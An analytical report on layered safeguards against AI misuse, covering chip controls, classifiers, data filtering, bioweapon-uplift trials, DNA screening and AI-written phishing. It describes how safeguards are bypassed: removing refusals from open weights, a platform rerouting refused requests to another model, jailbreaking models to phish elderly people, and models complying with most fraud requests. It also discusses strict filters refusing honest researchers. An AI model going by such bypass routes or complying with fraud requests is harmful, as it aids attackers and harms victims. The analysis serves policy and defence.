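The paper does not estimate the risk of a real product. It describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, most of them based on expert judgement. The method is still useful for identifying which guesses matter. For example, if doubling the estimated number of attempts would push the risk over the threshold, a developer should not rely on good jailbreak test results to justify releasing the assistant.

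### Putting chip controls through the same model

Chip controls fit the second half of the method better than the first. They do not add to the evasion time of somebody who uses a hosted model, because that person never has to obtain a chip. For an attacker who needs hardware of their own, a control adds a delay at the start. If obtaining chips takes *C* weeks, the equation becomes:

p_controlled(r/Q + C) = p_uncontrolled(r/Q)

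The chip control imposes this delay once, after which the owner can make as many requests as the hardware allows. A classifier, by contrast, can obstruct every request.

Measuring *C* would be difficult because a developer cannot pay people to smuggle chips as a test, as it can pay them to attack its own classifier. The safety case already relies on expert judgement to assess illegal ways of evading account bans, and an analyst could estimate *C* in the same way, using prosecutions and black-market prices. The estimate would be much less certain than one based on thousands of hours of testing.

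Export controls are also meant to stop governments and large companies from training powerful models. An estimate based on novices' patience is of little use for judging how well they do this, because these buyers are few, have large budgets, and make decisions that depend on politics. A control that delays their models lowers novices' success rate only indirectly, by delaying when a model becomes available to download.

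Clymer and colleagues suggest that measures to make society more resilient, which also work indirectly, can enter the model as a lower chance of success or less damage per success. The effect of a chip control could enter in the same way, but somebody would first have to estimate it by other means. CSET's simulations of location checks do not go beyond the number of diverted chips detected, so they do not provide that estimate.

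### The arithmetic of three layers

A common argument for combining safeguards is that an attacker has to get past all of them. The following example and its percentages are invented.

Suppose an attacker faces one control at each of the three layers (chip, model and application), each control misses 20% of attempts, and the misses are independent. The share of attempts that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If half of the attackers find a route with fewer controls while the other half still face all three, the overall share that gets through is higher.

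| Route of the second half | Share of that half that gets through | Share of all attempts that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Faces all three layers | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Runs downloaded weights, so escapes the application layer | 4% | 2.4% |
| Also removes the model's safeguard | 20% | 10.4% |
| Also needs no controlled chips | 100% | 50.4% |

In the last row, for example, half of the attackers get through 0.8% of the time and the other half 100% of the time, for an average of 50.4%. An attempt gets through if no safeguard stops it, but it may still fail for other reasons.

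Bypass can therefore matter more than the strength of any one layer. If every control in the last row halved its miss rate to 10%, the overall share would fall from 50.4% to 50.05%. If the controls stayed the same but only a quarter of attackers could take the open route, it would fall to 25.6%. Each percentage point of attackers who move to a route without controls adds almost a full percentage point to the overall share.

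A company that tests only its own product would see none of this, because in every row of the table its classifier would still miss 20% of the attempts it received.

### Shared causes of failure

The figure of 0.8% also depends on the layers failing independently, which they often won't, because some attackers are better than others at getting past every kind of control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of attempts come from novices, whom each layer misses 5% of the time, and 20% come from experts, whom each layer misses 80% of the time. Each layer still misses 20% of attempts on average. But about half of the experts' attempts get past all three layers, so roughly 10% of all attempts do, nearly 13 times the figure for independent layers.

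A single event can also disable several safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the clearest case, which is publishing a model's weights. The developer loses control over monitoring, classifiers and account bans all at once, and the model's refusals are often easy to remove. Theft of the weights has the same effect. All four safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, even though a diagram of the hosted service might show them separately.

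Smaller weaknesses can have shared causes too. A false identity might pass both a cloud company's check on people who rent chips and a model host's check on its users. A disguised request that misleads the model may also mislead a classifier, especially if both learned from similar examples.

Developers can detect some shared failures by testing safeguards together. The main test in Clymer and colleagues' method runs the same attacks against refusals and classifiers, so its results include any tendency to fail together. Multiplying the results of separate tests would miss that tendency. Developers can also choose safeguards that rely on different things, such as a payment limit, which still works when a jailbreak has gotten past both the model and its classifier.

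### The falling cost of a given ability

Safeguards also weaken as technology improves, and at different rates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly AI prices are falling, based on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Over three years, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

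Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. They drop about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Prices also fell faster for mathematics than for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separately estimates a lower rate of 5 to 10 times a year. Neither estimate measures the cost of causing harm, and benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

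This trend mainly weakens the chip layer. AI prices have fallen much faster than the price of computing power, so a large part of the saving probably comes from models that need less computing for the same result. A legal threshold set in chips or processing power then permits more capable AI every year, and a smuggler needs to move fewer chips to supply the same capability. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. Location checks on data-centre chips do not affect people who use such cards.

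Cheaper AI may help the application layer, because a host can run a better classifier for the same money.

### How far open-weight models trail

The latest estimate of the gap between open and closed models dates from 3 December 2026. For each leading open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a broad index. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

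The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the gap in what developers can build longer than the gap in what the public can use.

Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its index in the first part of 2026, while in April CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The difference may come partly from the choice of questions. According to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. For instance, Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it did significantly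 worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software test.

For cyberattacks, AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months between open-weight and closed models in mid-2026. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It may not keep shrinking, since AISI notes that the open-weight models it tested had not yet had to match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 at the long end of AISI's 4-to-7-month range.

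A shorter gap weakens the application layer because it shrinks the adaptation buffer that a host's safeguards provide. It also weakens part of the model layer, because withholding or securing weights is useful for less time. The open-weight substitute may also be cheaper. According to AISI, cyber tasks that both models solved every time cost an average of $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

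If these estimates hold, a new ability is available only through hosted services for roughly three to ten months, and within about a year it runs on a consumer graphics card. By then, neither the host's filters nor controls on data-centre chips can stop an attacker. The only remaining safeguards are those the open-weight developer built into the model, such as the removal of dangerous training data, and an attacker can avoid these too if another developer publishes an equally capable model without them.

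## Bioweapon uplift

A safeguard against bioweapon uplift can prevent at most the harm that the model would otherwise have added. To measure how much a model adds, researchers give some beginners a language model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. So far, models have helped beginners a great deal with problems on a computer and much less with laboratory work.

### The laboratory trial

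*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human help on five tasks that represented practical skills involved in making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

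The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap, 68.8% against 55.3%, was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

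So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that having a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a more than doubled success rate. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

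How beginners used the models may explain part of the result. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% of them never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. The models also made frequent technical mistakes on another task, and a beginner may not know enough to notice them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial was easier than a real project in one respect, because the staff supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials. But models have improved greatly since 2025, and more experienced users may get more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

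### Tests on a computer

The effect was much larger in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each. Participants spent up to 13 hours on the hardest problems. They were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

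Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes this result less impressive. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

The figures of 4.16 and 1.4 measure different things and can both be right. A model can often answer a written question outright, but cannot handle equipment or see a mistake that nobody shows it. A written test therefore measures how much knowledge a model can supply, but is much weaker evidence of whether a beginner can use that knowledge in a laboratory.

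Developers' own trials have mostly tested planning. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in plans for acquiring a bioweapon, but that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic introduced stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic science background. Failing to rule out uplift takes far less evidence than proving that the model would help someone build a weapon. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues measured the model's own scores, so that test also doesn't show what a beginner could have done with the model.

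Policy groups draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that language models can give "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many predicted threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology. These positions are compatible because the first is about what models can do and the second is about what terrorists tend to choose, and the yearly risk depends on both.

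Neither trial measured how much safeguards reduce uplift. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their trial compares novices' chances of success with no model and with a less protected one. Zhang and colleagues left the commercial safeguards of mid-2025 in place, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. To measure what a classifier prevents, a laboratory trial would need a third group with a protected model. It would also need far more participants, because even the models' own effect was hard to detect.

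### Computing power for training and for use

A would-be weapon maker who downloads a model needs very little computing power. Running gpt-oss-120b on one H100 continuously for ten weeks would use 1,680 chip-hours, less than a thousandth of the 2.1 million used to train it. Export licences and location checks do almost nothing to stop such a person, who can buy or rent one chip legally.

Chip controls are more likely to affect the training of new models, but this is less certain in biology, where a dangerous model can be far smaller than a leading chatbot. Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers are biological-sequence models, which learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences as a language model learns from text. They can predict how a genetic change will affect an organism or propose new sequences, and researchers use them to develop drugs.

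President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

At its peak an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40% of that during training, the two thresholds work out as:

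biological threshold: 10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69,000 H100-hours

general threshold: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million H100-hours

A hundred H100s would reach the biological threshold in about a month. On the same assumption, training gpt-oss-120b took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 30 times the biological threshold but only 3% of the general one.

The order only required reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so its lower threshold for biology no longer applies. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has no such threshold. A company with about 760 H100s, just below the rule's limit, could complete a training run of 10²³ operations in four days. A chip rule strict enough to catch models of that size would also cover many university laboratories and small drug companies.

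### Removing biological knowledge from a model

Data filtering suits dangerous biology better than most harmful subjects, because dangerous biology depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Consistent with this, *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering worked well in its language models.

The results for biological-sequence models are less encouraging. Developers of these models have also excluded data on dangerous organisms from training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measures how well this works across three kinds of knowledge about viruses. In some cases, further training quickly restored the excluded knowledge. The filtered models also seemed to contain some useful signals even without further training.

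A plausible explanation is that living things have a lot in common, so a sequence model learns general patterns that may also hold for the organisms its developers left out of the training data. A language model can't easily work out a missing laboratory fact from unrelated text. Wei and colleagues conclude that filtering has serious weaknesses as the only safeguard. They do not show that it is useless, and restoring a model's score on a prediction test falls far short of making a weapon.

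Sequence models probably matter less to a lone beginner than to people with training, who can judge what the model proposes and test it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release these models without even basic safety assessments. Filtering the training data also affects vaccine designers more directly with these models than with a chatbot, since they may need the model to work well on exactly the viruses its developers excluded.

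Knowledge can also reach a new model through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes large, unauthorised distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when the copied answers had little to do with those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. A company therefore can't control what its competitors' models learn by filtering its own training data or training its own model to refuse requests.

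### Five cases at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about real users comes from the same report, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five cases of research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not name the institutions or countries. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

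In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more dangerous, and a military institute was to carry it out. An investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

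In this case the classifier stopped every exchange it received about the application, but the platform made the refusals much less important by giving its customers a way to bypass them.

The other cases went less well for the classifiers:

- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest, and the company judges that the researcher got mainly clerical help.
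- A customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application about how certain viruses evade the immune system. It took about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it.
- In two further cases, researchers used Claude in work on toxins that had a stated medical purpose but could also have produced harmful substances. The work went ahead largely without interruption.

The classifiers allowed the toxin work by design. Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known mass-casualty weapons, but these users were experts working on new substances. The same knowledge could serve a drug or weapons programme, and Anthropic concludes that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical subjects.

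Even an honest account of a user's intentions might not reveal whether their work contributes to a weapon. According to the report, most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A researcher in that position could truthfully tell a host that their purpose was peaceful.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, was less cautious than the company. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's published evidence does not establish that much, and other researchers can't test either interpretation because the company withheld the identifying details.

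The report also can't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and could describe only activity it had detected. A separate review of 30 days of use by institutions linked to adversarial states found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

### False refusals and vetted access

A host that cannot tell honest biologists from dangerous ones can make its filters stricter, but then it turns away more honest biologists. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which restricts a wide range of biological research questions. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company also says it erred on the side of caution in the five cases. Stricter filters mainly hinder honest researchers who study vaccines, toxins and disease outbreaks.

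More accurate filters cannot distinguish harmful users from honest ones when their requests are identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 researchers ask the same technical question and ten of them have a harmful purpose. A filter that reads only the question has to treat them all the same, so it either helps the ten or refuses the 9,990 honest researchers as well.

Under a vetted-access scheme, the host also checks a researcher's identity, employer and field of work, then relaxes some filters for those it approves. Suppose the check admits 95% of the honest researchers and 20% of the dangerous ones. The host now helps about 9,490 honest researchers and two dangerous ones, and refuses about 500 honest people. These might include students, independent researchers, and scientists at institutions the host has never heard of.

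Anthropic argues that trusted-user schemes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It wants hosts to combine them with filters on the most dangerous content and to keep enough records to detect misuse. Its own cases suggest that vetting would be weakest against people like the researchers they describe, who had real scientific jobs and, in some cases, state support. A government that wanted access could give an employee a real university post. If the check admitted all ten dangerous researchers, it would not reduce the harm, and the host would still be refusing 500 honest people.

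Vetting someone's employer also means deciding which countries and institutions to trust. A private company may have little basis for that decision, and a mistake could cut a legitimate laboratory off from tools its competitors use.

### Screening orders for DNA

A person who has learned how to make a dangerous organism still needs the materials. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from suppliers, which can check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. This screening lies outside the chip, model and application layers because it withholds a physical product, so it works the same way whether the customer got help from a hosted chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook.

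AI can also weaken screening. Researchers showed that protein-design software could produce variants that existing screening tools did not reliably catch, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The researchers then patched the gap. This resembles repairing a classifier, except that many separate suppliers have to install the fix.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary until recently. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a national policy that makes screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article that relays a report in *Science*. Federally funded researchers who work with synthetic DNA will have to buy the DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders.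 The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

The biosecurity experts whom 王 quotes welcome the policy but see large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that it covers only federally funded researchers, and hopes suppliers will voluntarily screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it does not apply abroad or to the many benchtop machines already in use. She also says people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST, the standards agency that has to implement the policy, will get enough money to do it.

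The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should cover them. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a suitable bill, U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which went to committee and is not law. The bill would order the Commerce Department to write security rules for DNA synthesis. These would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill also provides for audits and for tests in which people deliberately try to get past the screening, as Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains.

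*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to the American market. Suppliers with few American customers would have less incentive to do so.

The burden of screening falls mainly on suppliers and on the biosafety staff of research institutions, who Esvelt expects will have much more work. AI developers and the people who adapt their models bear almost none of it. Screening doesn't require anyone to judge whether a conversation about biology is dangerous, though suppliers face a similar problem when a legitimate laboratory orders a sequence on the list.

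*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends screening audit logs before DNA synthesis and adding input and output filters to biological design tools. The logs could help DNA suppliers make better decisions, because suppliers could consider how a sequence was designed as well as the sequence itself. But people who design sequences on their own computers could choose not to keep a log, so suppliers would have to decide whether to accept orders without one.

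### Which choices would matter

Another way to compare these controls is to imagine that an attack has already happened and ask which decisions allowed it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, does this for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and their co-authors examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments at different stages of a model's life could contribute to such an attack. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

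An attack could prove the predictions wrong, while most warnings about AI and terrorism are too general to be tested this way. But the evidence would come from a single event, which might be unusual.

The study usefully considers distributors, which are easy to overlook. After a developer publishes a model, the sites that host copies decide whether to carry versions with the safeguards removed. In a biological attack, the developer's decisions about filtering and release would come first, then the distributor's decision about altered copies, and then the government's decision about which DNA buyers to screen. A mistake at one stage leaves more for the later stages to stop. For example, DNA screening might still stop a novice who had used a model without safeguards.

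### A novice, a trained group and a state

The same safeguard can be a serious obstacle to one attacker and a minor inconvenience to another.

| Attacker | Chip layer | Model layer | Application layer | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Almost none: one chip is enough | Filtering may help, unless another model has the knowledge | Strong on a well-defended hosted model, none on a downloaded one | Strong where suppliers screen everyone |
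| Trained group | Little for running models, some for training large ones | Weak: members may be able to supply the missing data | Partial: expert requests look legitimate | Partial: members may know other ways to get materials |
| State | May delay the training of its own leading models | Very weak: it has its own experts | Weak as a barrier, but may reveal what it is working on | Weak: it can make its own DNA |

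Application-layer safeguards and DNA screening do most against novices, who were also the least able to succeed in the laboratory trial. These safeguards still matter because there are far more untrained people than virologists, and about 5% of the trial's participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, with or without a model. But evidence that a model gives novices little help doesn't show that it is safe in the hands of a trained group. Trained users know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so each useful reply may help them more.

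RAND analysts drew a similar division in an August 2026 report that treats AI-enabled bioweapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). They considered only events at least ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic and sorted possible attackers into six types. Governments and companies may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly cannot block a state, which has to be deterred. According to ScholarPeer's summary of the report, groups driven by ideology are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt.

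None of the three AI layers deters anyone directly. A host's records could support deterrence by helping a government establish what another state is doing, and Anthropic says its users sometimes disclose such information by accident. The cases also show that this approach is limited, because researchers who lose access to one company's model can switch to a model whose use leaves no records that outsiders can see.

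RAND proposes nine overlapping defences. Several would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build, while open-weight models trail closed ones by only three to ten months. One proposal directly addresses the trained group, whose members might ask a chatbot only questions that seem legitimate and place only ordinary orders. AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies would pool their warning signs, because the combined records may show a pattern that no single organisation can see in its own.

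## Fraud and impersonation

Most fraud depends on ordinary abilities, unlike making a biological weapon, which takes rare knowledge and materials. AI can write a message that persuades someone to respond, imitate the voice or face of a person they trust, and keep up a conversation until they agree to pay. The payment usually has to pass through a bank, a card company or a cryptocurrency exchange, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

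Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes a scam that nearly succeeded against Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer. He told a Senate panel in 2023 that he had received a tearful call from what seemed to be his son, who said he was in jail after a car accident. The scammers wanted Schildhorn to wire money to a man posing as his son's lawyer, but his real son called before Schildhorn sent it. Several companies could in principle have stopped this fraud, including the phone network, the bank and the company whose software imitated the voice.

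### What the loss figures attribute to AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The report counts AI-related complaints for the first time. There were 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

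Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Another $30 million came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. Losses to that crime, with or without AI, totaled $3 billion. Distress scams, which imitate the voice of a relative in trouble, get a lot of publicity but cost victims just over $5 million.

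These figures probably leave out a lot of AI use, because victims often cannot tell that a message or profile came from a model. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, in which people lost more than $8 billion in total. But a complaint that mentions AI does not prove that the fraud depended on it, since a human-written script might have worked too. The $893 million is therefore a poor measure of how much AI added to fraud losses, and the true amount could be higher or lower.

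The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025. This total should not be added to the FBI's, because people can report the same loss to both agencies. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate meant to account for unreported losses. It puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so the higher AI figure seems to come from scaling up the FBI's number and adds little independent evidence.

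Britain's banking trade association, UK Finance (2026), reported fraud losses of almost £1.3 billion for 2025 but did not estimate AI's share. Losses to criminals posing as a bank, the police or another organisation fell by 12%, even though voice cloning had become easier. In the United States, people aged 60 and over reported losing $413 million to government impersonation in 2025, roughly double the $208 million reported in 2024. AI tools were available in both countries, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

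### Phishing experiments

Experiments can measure AI's effect more directly. Most study phishing, in which a sender poses as a trustworthy source to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a password or send money.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that emails written by a GPT model drew more clicks than generic phishing emails but fewer than emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that searched the web for information about each person, then wrote and sent them a personalized email without human help.

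The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked the link.

| Type of email | Clicked in 2023 | Clicked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by people using expert methods | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
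| Written by AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The AI emails caught up with the human ones partly because the human ones did worse in the second study. The two studies used different participants and emails, so the table does not give a reliable rate of improvement. With about 25 people in a group, a result of 54% has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points. The evidence for the large gap between the AI emails and the generic one is much stronger than the evidence for the apparent tie with human experts.

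The difference in cost is clearer. Researching a person and writing them an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated tool cost about four cents an email. For a thousand people, that is $40 compared with more than 560 hours of work. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. Personalizing an email used to be worth a fraudster's time only when the target was valuable, but at four cents an email it can be worthwhile for any target.

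### The test with older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test of AI-written phishing on older people, conducted with Reuters journalists. The researchers recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each one to three emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, so about 4.5% of the 268 emails succeeded.

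Five companies' models wrote the emails. Eight of the 12 clicks were on emails written by Meta's AI, but the numbers are too small to show which model is the most persuasive. No group received human-written emails, so the test shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but not that it does so better than ordinary phishing. The click rate may be low because the volunteers knew they were in a study about email. A click is also only the first step towards a loss. One person who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

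### Newer studies

The 2026 research gives a more complicated picture of personalisation. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans to judge emails that GPT-4o had written for them using four levels of information. The first used only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project.

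Each step up in level raised the average rating by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale of how convincing the email was, and raised the odds that someone would choose to open the link by 28%. The odds roughly doubled over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to email made people more suspicious, so even a model with a lot of information about someone can arouse suspicion by getting one fact wrong.

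Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing and said what they would do instead of doing it, so this study did not replicate the earlier experiments. A field experiment by Czybik and colleagues comes closer. According to Francia and colleagues, it delivered AI-written emails based on web searches to about 7,700 people and measured their clicks. Francia and colleagues say the findings so far are mixed on how persuasive such emails are. The early result that AI matches human experts still rests mainly on one small study.

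### Models that run at home

Controls on data-centre chips have very little effect on fraud, because a fraudster doesn't need a data centre. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, can run with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. Voice-cloning models are generally smaller than language models, and people already run open-weight ones on their own machines.

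Export licences, location checks and the US remote-access rule do not cover these computers.

Chip controls could still slow the training of more persuasive models. That would come too late to prevent most of the harm, because people can already download models at least as capable as the one that wrote the AI emails in the 2024 experiment. Those copies would remain in use even if all training stopped.

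### Why refusals and filtering do little

Safeguards in the weights have a different problem, which is that a fraudulent message can be identical to an honest one. Suppose someone asks a model to write a short message from a grandson who has lost his wallet and needs money for a train home. The message would be the same whether the grandson or a stranger requested it, so the model could not tell from the message who was asking.

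Heiding and colleagues conclude that only the sender's intention separates a good phishing email from an honest one. Stricter refusals would therefore also turn away honest users, such as a bank warning customers about suspicious payments, a charity asking for urgent donations after a disaster, or a company that needs realistic examples to train its staff to recognise phishing.

Refusals can still stop people who openly ask for help with a crime. In the 2025 study, Heiding and Lermen sent 240 requests to six models, ten of each of four kinds per model. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests of one or more kinds. The samples were small and developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between models, because a fraudster can choose whichever model is most likely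 to comply.

Data filtering suits fraud even less because, unlike with dangerous biology, there is no small set of specialised documents to remove. A model learns to write a convincing bank letter from ordinary letters, notices and advertisements. Filtering out known scam messages would leave these in the training data, and few people would want to use a model trained without them.

Imitating a particular person's voice is a narrower ability than writing, so developers have more choice about whether to provide it. A company can sell a speech product that offers only a fixed set of voices and cannot copy a voice from a customer's recording. Customers who just want a text read aloud would lose little. This restriction would not affect cloning models that people have already downloaded.

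### Detection by the recipient's side

Models can also help people recognise fraud. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Even a much lower rate could produce large numbers of false alarms, the same problem that hosts' classifiers face.

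This result is consistent with the claim that honest and fraudulent messages can be identical, because the detector had the sender's address as well as the text. An email provider can see even more, such as where a link leads and how many other people received the same message. The company that hosts the writing model has none of this information when a customer asks for a letter, so a filter at the receiving end is better placed to detect fraud. Such a filter also covers messages written with a downloaded model.

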